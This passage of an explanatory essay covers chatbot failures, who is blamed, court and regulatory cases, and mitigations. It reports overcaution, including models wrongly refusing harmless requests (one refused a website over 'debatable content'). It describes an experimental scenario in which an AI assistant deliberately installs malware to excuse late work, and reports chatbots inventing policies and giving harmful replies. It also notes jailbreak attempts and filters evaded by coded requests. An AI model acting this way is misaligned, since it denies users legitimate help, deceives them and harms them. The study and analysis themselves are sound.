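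Some onlookers blamed people, while others blamed technology that had escaped human control. Neff and Nagy argue instead that the posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from people and software acting together, which they call "symbiotic agency". Some critics blamed Microsoft more directly. Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

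### Should the users come first?

Scherer gives several reasons not to put most of the blame on the people a chatbot learns from. It may be impossible to trace a remark to its source, because the chatbot takes in more text than anyone could check. If thousands of people each contributed a little, it could be unfair to hold any one of them responsible. People may also teach a chatbot something bad by accident, for example when it misses the context of a joke or when they don't know it is observing them.

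He also sees a case for leniency towards designers. Rules of politeness vary with the situation and the culture, so nobody could write them all down in advance, and restrictions that keep a program from learning bad things might also keep it from learning good ones. These arguments mainly concern chatbots that keep learning after release. They matter less for a chatbot that agrees with an insult in the user's latest message, since the source is visible in the thread.

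Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues separate responsibility from accountability, meaning an obligation to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again. In their view, everyone who interacted with Tay shared responsibility for its behaviour, but only Microsoft was accountable. Users should answer for their own messages. This division is sensible because Microsoft, unlike Tay's users, could have changed its design.

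### Did Tay mean what it wrote?

Some commentators called Tay a racist, as they might a person. The objection is that Tay could not think, so it had no beliefs about anyone. On this view, Tay assembled its offensive posts from language that people had supplied, and commentators mistook the posts for expressions of belief because they were in the habit of treating a chatbot as a member of human society.

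One reply is that the harm didn't depend on Tay's beliefs, because Quinn was publicly insulted whether or not the program understood the insult. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues accept that Tay had no grasp of right and wrong, and take this as a reason to expect more of its designers, who they say should have foreseen the danger.

Replying that Tay did more than parrot, as Scherer believed, doesn't answer the objection even if it is true, because a program can compose a new sentence without believing it.

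Neff and Nagy's analysis suggests that what people believe about a chatbot affects what they do with it, and so affects what it writes. Users who imagined that Tay had opinions asked for them, and Tay's replies gave them more to react to. The mistake about Tay's mind therefore helped produce the offensive posts, and people repeated it when they described the posts afterwards.

People can blame a program without believing it has much of a mind. In Joo's second study, participants rated the AI's mind at only 3.03 out of 7 even after reading about its hobbies and its dog, yet they still put some of the blame on it. When people call a chatbot racist, they may often mean that its output is racist, much as they would call a poster racist.

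The objection is right about Tay's lack of understanding, but that doesn't excuse anyone at Microsoft. If the program can't be guilty, only people and companies can be blamed. The same reasoning weakens the "baby robot" stories, because a program that doesn't understand abuse is a poor choice of victim.

### From one chatbot to all of them

Onlookers may also think worse of chatbots that had nothing to do with the incident. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested this moral spillover in two experiments with American participants. Everyone read about an assistant at work on the day of an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to excuse its own late work, and the damage disrupted its colleagues' work too. In the other, it followed normal procedure.

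In the first experiment, 720 people were given a description of either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant, then rated that assistant and others of the same kind. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant, called Ezal, was either an AI or a human, and participants rated both AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

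| Group that people rated | After normal behaviour | After the misdeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, the misdeed damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In the second, one AI's misdeed lowered opinions of AIs in general, while one human's misdeed had no clear effect on opinions of humanity. The average rating of how much AIs deserve moral concern also fell, from 4.28 to 3.65.

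Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to how far opinions moved. Even after the misdeed, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

The difference may also be reasonable, because most participants had far less experience of AIs than of humans and so could learn more from one bad example of an AI. The researchers suggest something similar, and add that people may see AIs as all much alike. They changed several things between the experiments, including the name, the breadth of the group and the number of groups each person rated, so it isn't certain which of these stopped the spillover among humans.

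The story also specified a bad intention, which is rare in real incidents. When DPD's chatbot swore, nobody had reason to think it meant to harm the company. Such a failure might damage other chatbots' reputations less.

The damage from ordinary mistakes can also spread. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure lowered opinions of other people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which people used several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use the others, even for unrelated tasks.

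If spillover works this way in the market, customers could stop using a careful shop's chatbot because a competitor's chatbot insulted someone. The forecasting result suggests that spillover can occur even when a system has no name or personality and doesn't hold conversations.

None of these experiments tested whether damage also spreads among conventional software such as forms or menus. The study of forecasting algorithms comes closest, but it didn't compare them with a chatbot. A direct test could show some people a sneering message from Mia and others a wrong date on the tracking page, then ask each group about other shops' chatbots and tracking pages. If the damage spreads because people have limited experience, it should spread less among tracking pages, which most customers have used many times, and the gap should narrow as people use more chatbots.

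## How do courts, regulators and platforms treat a chatbot's words?

A court judging a chatbot's reply has to decide what kind of thing went wrong. If a shop's chatbot, Mia, promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer, the customer's lawyer could call the promise a statement by the shop or the result of a defective product. The shop's lawyer could answer that Mia only passed on text from other websites, or that her message is speech, which the law protects. Each description changes what the two sides have to prove.

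| How a court treats the output | Ordinary software | A chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Product defect | A medicine app skips a reminder. The court asks whether bad code or design caused the injury. | The court looks for a fault in the design, such as a missing age check. One harmful sentence may not count as a defect. |
| Statement by the company | A tracking page shows the wrong date. The company answers for it as it would for a printed notice. | The company answers for a false promise, although no employee wrote it. |
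| Third-party content | A shop's website displays a customer's libellous review. The shop may be liable only after someone reports it. | The company argues that the reply repeats other people's text. This is harder to argue if the model added something. |
| Protected speech | The defence rarely arises, because a crash or a wrong total expresses nothing. | The company argues that a penalty would restrict expression, or its users' right to receive it. |

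The categories can overlap, and the details vary between countries. It is usually easy to choose a category for an ordinary bug, but when the dispute is about a chatbot's reply, the choice can decide the case.

### An airline's chatbot and its web page

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's reply as a statement by the company. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to an Air Canada page that gave the opposite rule. The airline refused the refund, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

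The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt showed, as that claim requires, that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the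 site against another.

On his blog, Barry Sookman (2024) calls the Air Canada decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. The step may be smaller than it looks. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, but an employee had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. This suggests that somebody may have written the wrong answer in advance.

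The reasoning in the Air Canada case would also cover a generated reply, because it depends on whose website carried the words. Reasonable care would be harder to judge, because nobody can review generated replies in advance and a court would have to decide how much testing is enough. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, and a company that submitted clear terms might do better.

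A customer can claim as Moffatt did only if false information cost them money. A sneering message from Mia about late birthday shopping misstates no policy and costs the customer no money. DPD's customer would have had the same difficulty claiming for the chatbot's swearing.

### Product or speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which users create characters and chat with them. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). She also sued the company's founders and Google. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for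 AI Chatbot*, 2025).

The company's main defence was the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the United States Constitution. Courthouse News reports that it cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," an idea that had counted against the airline in the Air Canada case.

The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. AEI, an American think tank, says it did so partly because Garcia wanted a court order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked. In case the speech defence failed, the company argued that its app was a service rather than a product, according to the legal education site Quimbee.

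On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case against Character Technologies go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech at that stage. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to the news report *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Because the ruling left the speech question open, Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, goes too far in reporting that the court rejected the defence because chatbots don't produce speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis of the question "cursory".

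According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Conway was willing to treat the app as a product only where the alleged defect came from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Under that test, a missing age check would count as design, but a character's opinion would not. Many replies would be hard to classify. If a model tells a lonely child that it loves him, the sentence is an expression, but the developer may also have trained the model to be affectionate.

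With ordinary software, a court rarely has to separate the code from its output. If a medicine app skips a reminder, the faulty code and the missing message are parts of the same defect. Someone suing over a chatbot's reply has to examine the developer's earlier choices, such as how it trained the model or whether it tested long conversations.

The ruling allowed the claims to continue without deciding whether they were true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in 2026 for an undisclosed amount, according to Dupré's December 2026 report in Futurism, and Jones dates the dismissal of Garcia's case to October. No jury tested the claims, and the courts gave no final answer on either speech or product design.

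### The states' terms for a bankrupt chatbot company

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and potential investors' worries about litigation. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

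Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their safety terms:

- check users' ages by more than the birthday they enter
- restrict open-ended chats with minors
- remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- provide safeguards for users in crisis
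- stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human.

The company had already ended open-ended chat for users under 18. The states objected that the change didn't protect children whom the company mistook for adults, that users could get around it, and that a buyer could reverse it because it was voluntary.

A regulator can demand terms like these without settling whether a reply is speech or part of a product, by treating the failure as a breach of consumer protection or licensing rules. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor, a clear case of the impostor effect.

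The states also wanted limits on how people's chats were used. Jones recounts that a character posing as a therapist replied to consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company was now offering users' chats for sale, and a court that followed the Air Canada reasoning might treat the character's statement as the company's own promise.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that bidders for Character.AI received a draft contract containing none of the states' nine conditions. In November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes their argument that the platform could not change hands without the safeguards required by consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws.

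Character.ai named a winning bidder on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed the month before, offered more than $32 million for the platform. Under the deal, it will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The announcement includes a promise to maintain "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't mention age checks or characters that pose as doctors. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

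### Google's AI answers and the links below them

Boyd points out that Character Technologies wanted the legal protection given to speakers, while Google defended its AI answers in Germany by arguing that its system only conveyed what other people had written.

Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected Google's argument on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about the "AI overview" above Google's search results. When someone typed one company's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had mixed in information about other companies, which none of the linked pages connected with the publishers.

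The judges compared the overview with two older features on which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled. Such a direct legal comparison between generated text and more conventional software is unusual.

| Google feature | Whose content is it? | When must Google act? |
|---|---|---|
| Search results (2018 ruling) | The linked websites' | After a specific report of an obvious violation |
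| Suggested search words (2013 ruling) | Google's own, based on users' searches | Once it knows of a possible violation |
| AI overview (2026 ruling) | Google's own statement | At the latest after a report, even if the violation isn't obvious |

The 2018 ruling protected search engines because they can't check every page they list and because people couldn't use the internet sensibly without them. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to the overview. Google could compare its summary with the linked pages, and people could still find those pages without a summary. The overview also went further than a suggested search term, because it answered the question as well as proposing it.

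Google's lawyers argued that users could check the AI overview's links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the full article would correct it, and that the overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check all the links. The judges also worried that the publishers might have nobody to sue if Google weren't responsible, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over a claim that those websites had never made.

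The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. On a static page, an editor can obey such an order by deleting the sentence. But a search eight days after the publishers first complained had produced a new text with similar main points. Google later argued that the system no longer displayed the disputed text, but the court still issued the order.

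The Munich ruling isn't final. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. A Berlin court ruled on AI search answers days after the Munich judgment, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, writes that the two decisions take different approaches.

The Munich case also concerned a search page rather than a messaging channel, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot. Mia writes in her own words too, and she may give no links. If she wrongly told customers that a rival shop was a scam, her operator would have trouble arguing that the claim was someone else's content.

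### Rules for companion chatbots

California has set legal duties for one kind of chatbot instead of leaving courts to extend older legal categories to it. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

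| Subject | What the operator must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human | It doesn't expressly forbid a character from claiming to be human after the notice |
| Minors | Tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours by default and suggest a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | It doesn't require age checks or mention other kinds of written sexual role-play |
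| Self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service | It doesn't set a maximum failure rate |

These gaps matter for personas like Meta's "Big sis Billie", which claimed to be real despite a warning, and for apps like Talkie, which relied on children to give their real age. An operator owes a child the extra duties only if it knows the user is a child.

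Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report every year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean that the software detects distress well or that many users are distressed, and it won't include the cases the software missed.

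The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill for lawmakers, gives the bill's purpose as addressing the risk of emotional manipulation, particularly in chatbots' responses to users who mention suicide. This helps explain why the law places no similar duty on static software. A tracking page can't form a relationship with a child, and nobody can confide in it. If a health charity's form needs a crisis number, an editor can add it once and every visitor will see it. General consumer law still applies to both chatbots and static software.

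Whether the law applies, though, depends on the bot's relationship with the user, not on whether a language model writes its replies. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers. It therefore doesn't cover Mia, even though she runs on a language model and a despairing customer could confide in her.

California considered two bills in 2026 that would go further, both listed in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). AB 2023, on children's safety, passed a Senate committee in August, but a senator had it moved to the inactive file on 30 August. SB 300 would amend SB 243's main safety duties. LegiScan records that an Assembly committee approved it by 12 votes to 1 in July and sent it to the appropriations committee.

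### Removal by platforms

Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision, Garcia's lawsuit lasted about two years, and the Munich publishers needed nearly four months to get an urgent order. Apple removed the companion app Talkie in the same month that journalists published parents' complaints about it. An app store can act this quickly because it only has to apply its own rules, not decide whether a reply is speech, a product or someone else's content.

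Its power ends at its own shop door, however, and Talkie stayed available elsewhere.

Messaging services also choose which bots to admit. In October 2025, Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's business service from 15 January 2026, while still allowing companies to use AI for customer support. The terms allowed Mia but excluded ChatGPT, regardless of what either bot had written. ChatGPT's users could move to its app or website.

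Removal from an app store is also a less precise remedy for a chatbot than for static software. If a static app contains an obscene picture, its developer can delete the picture and the store's reviewer can confirm that it is gone. The developer of a companion app can only show that its chatbot misbehaves less often in tests, so a store that readmits the app has to decide how many bad replies it will accept.

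## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

Suppose the shop wants Mia to help with late parcels without inventing refunds, sneering at customers or giving advice about medication. It can restrict Mia before launch, check messages during conversations, and plan for bad replies that still reach customers. Each measure also blocks or spoils some conversations that would have gone well.

### A narrower job

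The simplest restriction is on subject matter. An operator can, for example, instruct the model to answer only questions about parcels. A bot that refuses medical questions is less likely to give dangerous medical advice (the impostor effect), and one that won't discuss politics has fewer chances to start or agree with abuse. The bot can still make errors within the permitted subject. Cursor's support bot invented its one-device rule when answering the kind of question it was meant to handle.

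Models don't reliably stay within such limits. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave language models 21 jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. They asked the models valid questions, exam questions from unrelated fields, and the same exam questions reworded to look relevant to the job. The table shows some of the English results as percentages.

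| Model | Valid questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a reminder | 56.6 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) with a reminder | 98.3 | 98.4 | 85.4 |

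The reminder was a sentence added after each question, telling the model to return to the operator's instructions. It greatly improved Llama with almost no drawback, but it made Flash-Lite refuse 43% of the questions it was supposed to answer. An operator who tested only forbidden questions would have considered the reminder a success on both models. These models are now old, and the study compared them only with one another. A menu doesn't need this test, because customers can't enter off-topic questions.

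Operators in New York will soon have a legal reason to keep customer service bots on topic. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the state's new law exempts such a bot only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". None of the models Lei and colleagues tested fully met that standard.

### Pilots and long test conversations

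In a staged release, an operator lets in a few users at a time and fixes what goes wrong before admitting more. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, reached the public this way. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, during which officials tried to make the bot misbehave, and then tests with a dozen users and with 1,000. Two public pilots followed, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the government's app with 641. The bot appeared in the app in March 2026 without publicity, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch that May.

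The pilots exposed problems that staff could then fix. For example, the bot failed to answer some valid questions because they were ambiguously worded, so the developers enabled it to ask users what they meant. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the bot now answers 88% of questions within its scope, and that its accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%. Better models account for part of that rise. Many of the remaining inaccurate answers cover only part of the question. The service compared the bot's accuracy with that of earlier versions and consumer AI assistants, but not with that of a civil servant or a search of the website.

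The main drawback was delay, with nearly three years between the first prototype and the official launch. Errors are also harder to fix than on a static page. GOV.UK Chat's developers write that they can't make fixes for individual questions, because every change has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

Stanley and Lettie recount that New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, and that the bot went on to give answers that could have led people to break the law. The city responded by adding a disclaimer and describing the launch as a period of testing, but this warned users only after the bot had been advising the public.

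Pilots may also miss hostile crowds, as Microsoft's tests of Tay did. Testers therefore need to include people who want the bot to fail, as well as ordinary customers who make spelling mistakes or change the subject.

Long test conversations are particularly useful for detecting the yea-sayer effect, which often appears only after several messages. Lei and colleagues found that one failure can lead to more. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions in a fresh conversation, but only 53% immediately after it had accepted a disguised one. Other models held up better on plain questions, but all five became worse at refusing disguised ones. A thorough test should therefore include conversations in which the chatbot has already failed.

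### Filters before and after the model

An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. GOV.UK Chat uses both. Its pilots recorded 508 attempts to trick the bot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the Government Digital Service says the safeguards stopped them all. This is encouraging, but a true success rate of about 0.6% could still produce no successes in 508 attempts, and later attackers may be more skilled.

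*RealHarm* found that filters left a significant gap in protection. Filters are best suited to the instigator effect. They must also check the user's message to catch the yea-sayer effect, and the impostor effect is even harder to catch because dangerous advice can be polite.

Filters also block some harmless messages. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a filter on harmless real-world text, and on average they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. If those errors were independent, a service that filtered both would interrupt roughly 6% to 8% of harmless exchanges. The same filters blocked less than 1% of harmless messages that included images, so an operator needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

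A stricter system isn't necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models without separate filters and found that they wrongly refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. One refused to build a website because it would contain "debatable content". How often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that some blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Many also did worse when an attacker hid a request in a simple code.

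Filters can slow the conversation too. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds to answer on average. Users liked a version that showed the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but the developers would have to redesign some of the filters to support this.

Some filters remove personal information instead of blocking a message. This protects privacy, and GOV.UK Chat doesn't need the information because it gives only general guidance. But if the shop removed names, addresses and order numbers from customers' messages, Mia couldn't find their parcels.

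### Fixed replies, short conversations and human staff

For dangerous subjects, the operator can bypass the model. Software that recognises a mention of suicide or an overdose returns a message that experts wrote in advance, with a number to call. This is the most direct remedy for the impostor effect. However, the software can miss some messages because people in trouble don't always use the expected words. Stanley and Lettie warn that it may be hard to identify every high-stakes question. A prepared message may also seem cold to somebody who has just confided in the bot.

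Limiting the length of a conversation mainly addresses the yea-sayer effect. When a new conversation begins, the model no longer receives its own earlier concessions as input, unless the operator's software saves them. The right limit is hard to choose. In Salmani and Lewis's tests with a persistent user, replies began to worsen around the third or fourth message, so a limit of 50 would be far too high, but a limit of four would frustrate customers with ordinary problems. On a companion app, even a generous limit could cut somebody off during a crisis.

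A person can step in at different points. The customer can ask for an employee, an employee can approve each reply before the bot sends it, or an expert can check replies afterwards. CataractBot, for example, answers immediately but marks the answer as unverified until an expert reviews it. Any of these can catch all three effects if the reviewer pays attention.

Stanley and Lettie point out that reviewers may grow complacent, that a late correction may reach someone who has already acted, and that customers may skip the bot if staff are easy to reach. The last is a drawback for the operator, but not necessarily for the customer. People also lose some privacy when an employee reads their messages, though some GOV.UK Chat users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service doesn't yet offer. Stanley and Lettie give reasons for handovers, session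 limits and fixed replies rather than trial results, so the case for these measures depends mainly on reasoning about how they work.

### Age checks

An age check works only by determining which rules and filters apply, and so whether a child gets stricter protection against all three effects. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, reports that on 19 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version meant to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders.

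According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company doesn't rely only on the age that users give, but also uses software to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The software may move an adult to the teen version if its estimate changes. The adult can return to the adult version by verifying their age with an outside company, Persona, using an identity document or a selfie. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were annoyed at having to hand over more personal data because the software had misjudged their age.

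Errors in estimating users' ages are hard to avoid. A service with 100,000 users might have 10,000 under 18. If its software flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults will get the teen version, and 1,000 minors will stay in the adult one. With a stricter setting, the software would catch more minors, but more adults would be asked for identification.

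Koh argues that governments should make age checks compulsory. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls them an ineffective idea borrowed from social media rules and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The case for checks is strongest for companion apps such as Talkie, where relying on children to give their real age clearly failed. The loss of privacy from age checks would be hard to justify for a bot that only tracks parcels.

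### One late parcel, three designs

The shop could also choose a different design. The table compares three ways of handling a late parcel.

| What the customer wants to say | Buttons only | Free text with approved replies | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party is on Saturday, and will the parcel arrive in time? | The customer can't mention the party but can look up the delivery date | The bot gives the date if it recognises the question, and ignores the party | The bot can discuss the party and suggest collection, but may promise Saturday without any basis |
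| A neighbour signed for the parcel and has since moved away | No button fits | The bot asks the customer to rephrase, or answers a different question | The bot may suggest a sensible next step or invent a rule about lost parcels |
| A request for a rude poem about the shop | The customer can't enter it | The bot declines in a standard sentence | The bot may write it, as DPD's did |
| The customer can't cope any more | The customer can't say so, and nobody finds out | The bot gives a crisis number if it recognises the message, and may otherwise give a delivery date | The bot may respond kindly and give a number, or may offer harmful advice |

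This comparison follows from how the designs work, not from an experiment. The German study of the clothing shop's chatbot tested only part of the comparison, and its participants preferred buttons to typing. But buttons could handle the tasks in that study, unlike the problem of the missing neighbour.

The shop could use approved replies for refunds, legal rights and emergencies, and let the model write the rest. Or, as Stanley and Lettie suggest, it could use the model before launch to draft hundreds of replies for staff to correct. Customers would then see only reviewed text, but the bot couldn't answer questions those drafts didn't cover. A shop whose customers mostly ask about delivery dates may be better off with buttons and a quick route to an employee, even if that is duller.

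### Telling people it is a bot

An AI label costs almost nothing to add, but it may not make a chatbot less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the notice and the bot's instructions, which included an order to hide its aim of persuading them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the notice alone and 6.3 with the notice and the instructions.

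The AI label probably added little because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. It also had no meaningful effect on how warmly they felt towards the bot. The experiment compared identical chatbots with different notices and measured persuasion, so it can't show how a label affects reactions to an insult or a wrong answer. It also doesn't cover people who are deceived, like the New Jersey man who believed "Big sis Billie" was a woman. A label could matter a great deal for them if it stays on the screen and the persona doesn't contradict it.

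Disclosing the instructions worked better, but it also made people find the chatbot colder, think worse of the campaign behind it and support stronger penalties against it. A company would therefore have little incentive to tell customers that it had instructed its bot not to mention the phone line, even though that is what they would most need to know.

General warnings that a bot makes mistakes are also weak. Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies don't support the idea that disclaimers make people use chatbots more responsibly, and that cautious wording within the answer may work better. Some evidence supports warning people before they start. Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers judged a human-like bot more harshly, but that lowering their expectations removed this effect.

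The evidence on reducing human-like cues is mixed. Training models to be warm made them less accurate, and a female persona can attract sexual abuse. But human-like design softened reactions to some failed bookings, and most participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study wanted a more human-like chatbot. The shop could reasonably keep Mia's name and casual style but stop her from claiming feelings or a life outside the shop. New York's new law similarly bars companion chatbots from suggesting to children that the chatbots are real people with emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

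### What a chatbot's apology can do

Most chatbots apologise after a bad reply. *Who's Sorry Now* tested which kind of apology people prefer. Its 162 participants read about Alice, a fictional user whose chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a research article, or suggested nursing or teaching when she had said she liked solving problems. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one mentioned the harm to Alice.

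*Who's Sorry Now* found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the error, most clearly for the wrong booking time. For the stereotyped career advice, they preferred empathy, and some saw the explanation, which mentioned bias in the training data, as an excuse. For the invented article, no apology was clearly preferred once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants were less inclined to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article or the career advice than after the wrong time.

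The experiment compared apologies only with one another, and every apology came with a correct answer, so the results can't show whether apologising is better than simply fixing the mistake. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, whereas a real chatbot may get its explanation wrong, as Grok did in May 2025. An operator that wants explanatory apologies should therefore supply the cause of the error from its own records.

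Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, object that a chatbot can't truly apologise. Apologising means accepting responsibility and committing oneself to acting differently. In their view, a chatbot lacks the beliefs about itself, the intentions and the moral standing that this requires. They describe a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and understood the frustration before it had any information about the question.

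Magnus and colleagues accept that users can treat a chatbot's factual statements as a useful fiction, because somebody who takes its answer as testimony may learn something about the world. They reject the same defence of its apologies, because pretending that the chatbot is sorry teaches users only about an imaginary character. They allow that future chatbots might apologise only for real mistakes, and more strongly for serious ones, which would make the apology somewhat informative.

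Their argument about remorse and responsibility is convincing, but people may still prefer a polite correction to a blunt one. The experiment concerns what people like to read and the objection concerns what the words accomplish, so the two are compatible. A well-liked apology could even do harm if it satisfied a customer who was owed a refund.

### Who should speak instead

Companies sometimes respond to a scandal by blaming the users. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, tested this with 586 Americans, who read a news story about a fictional airline's chatbot and then the airline's response. The story blamed either the customers or another party, but the airline always blamed the customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them. The table shows the airline's average reputation on a scale from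 1 to 7.

| Whom the news story blamed | Response with sympathy | Response without sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| The airline, the chatbot or its developer | 4.29 | 3.46 |

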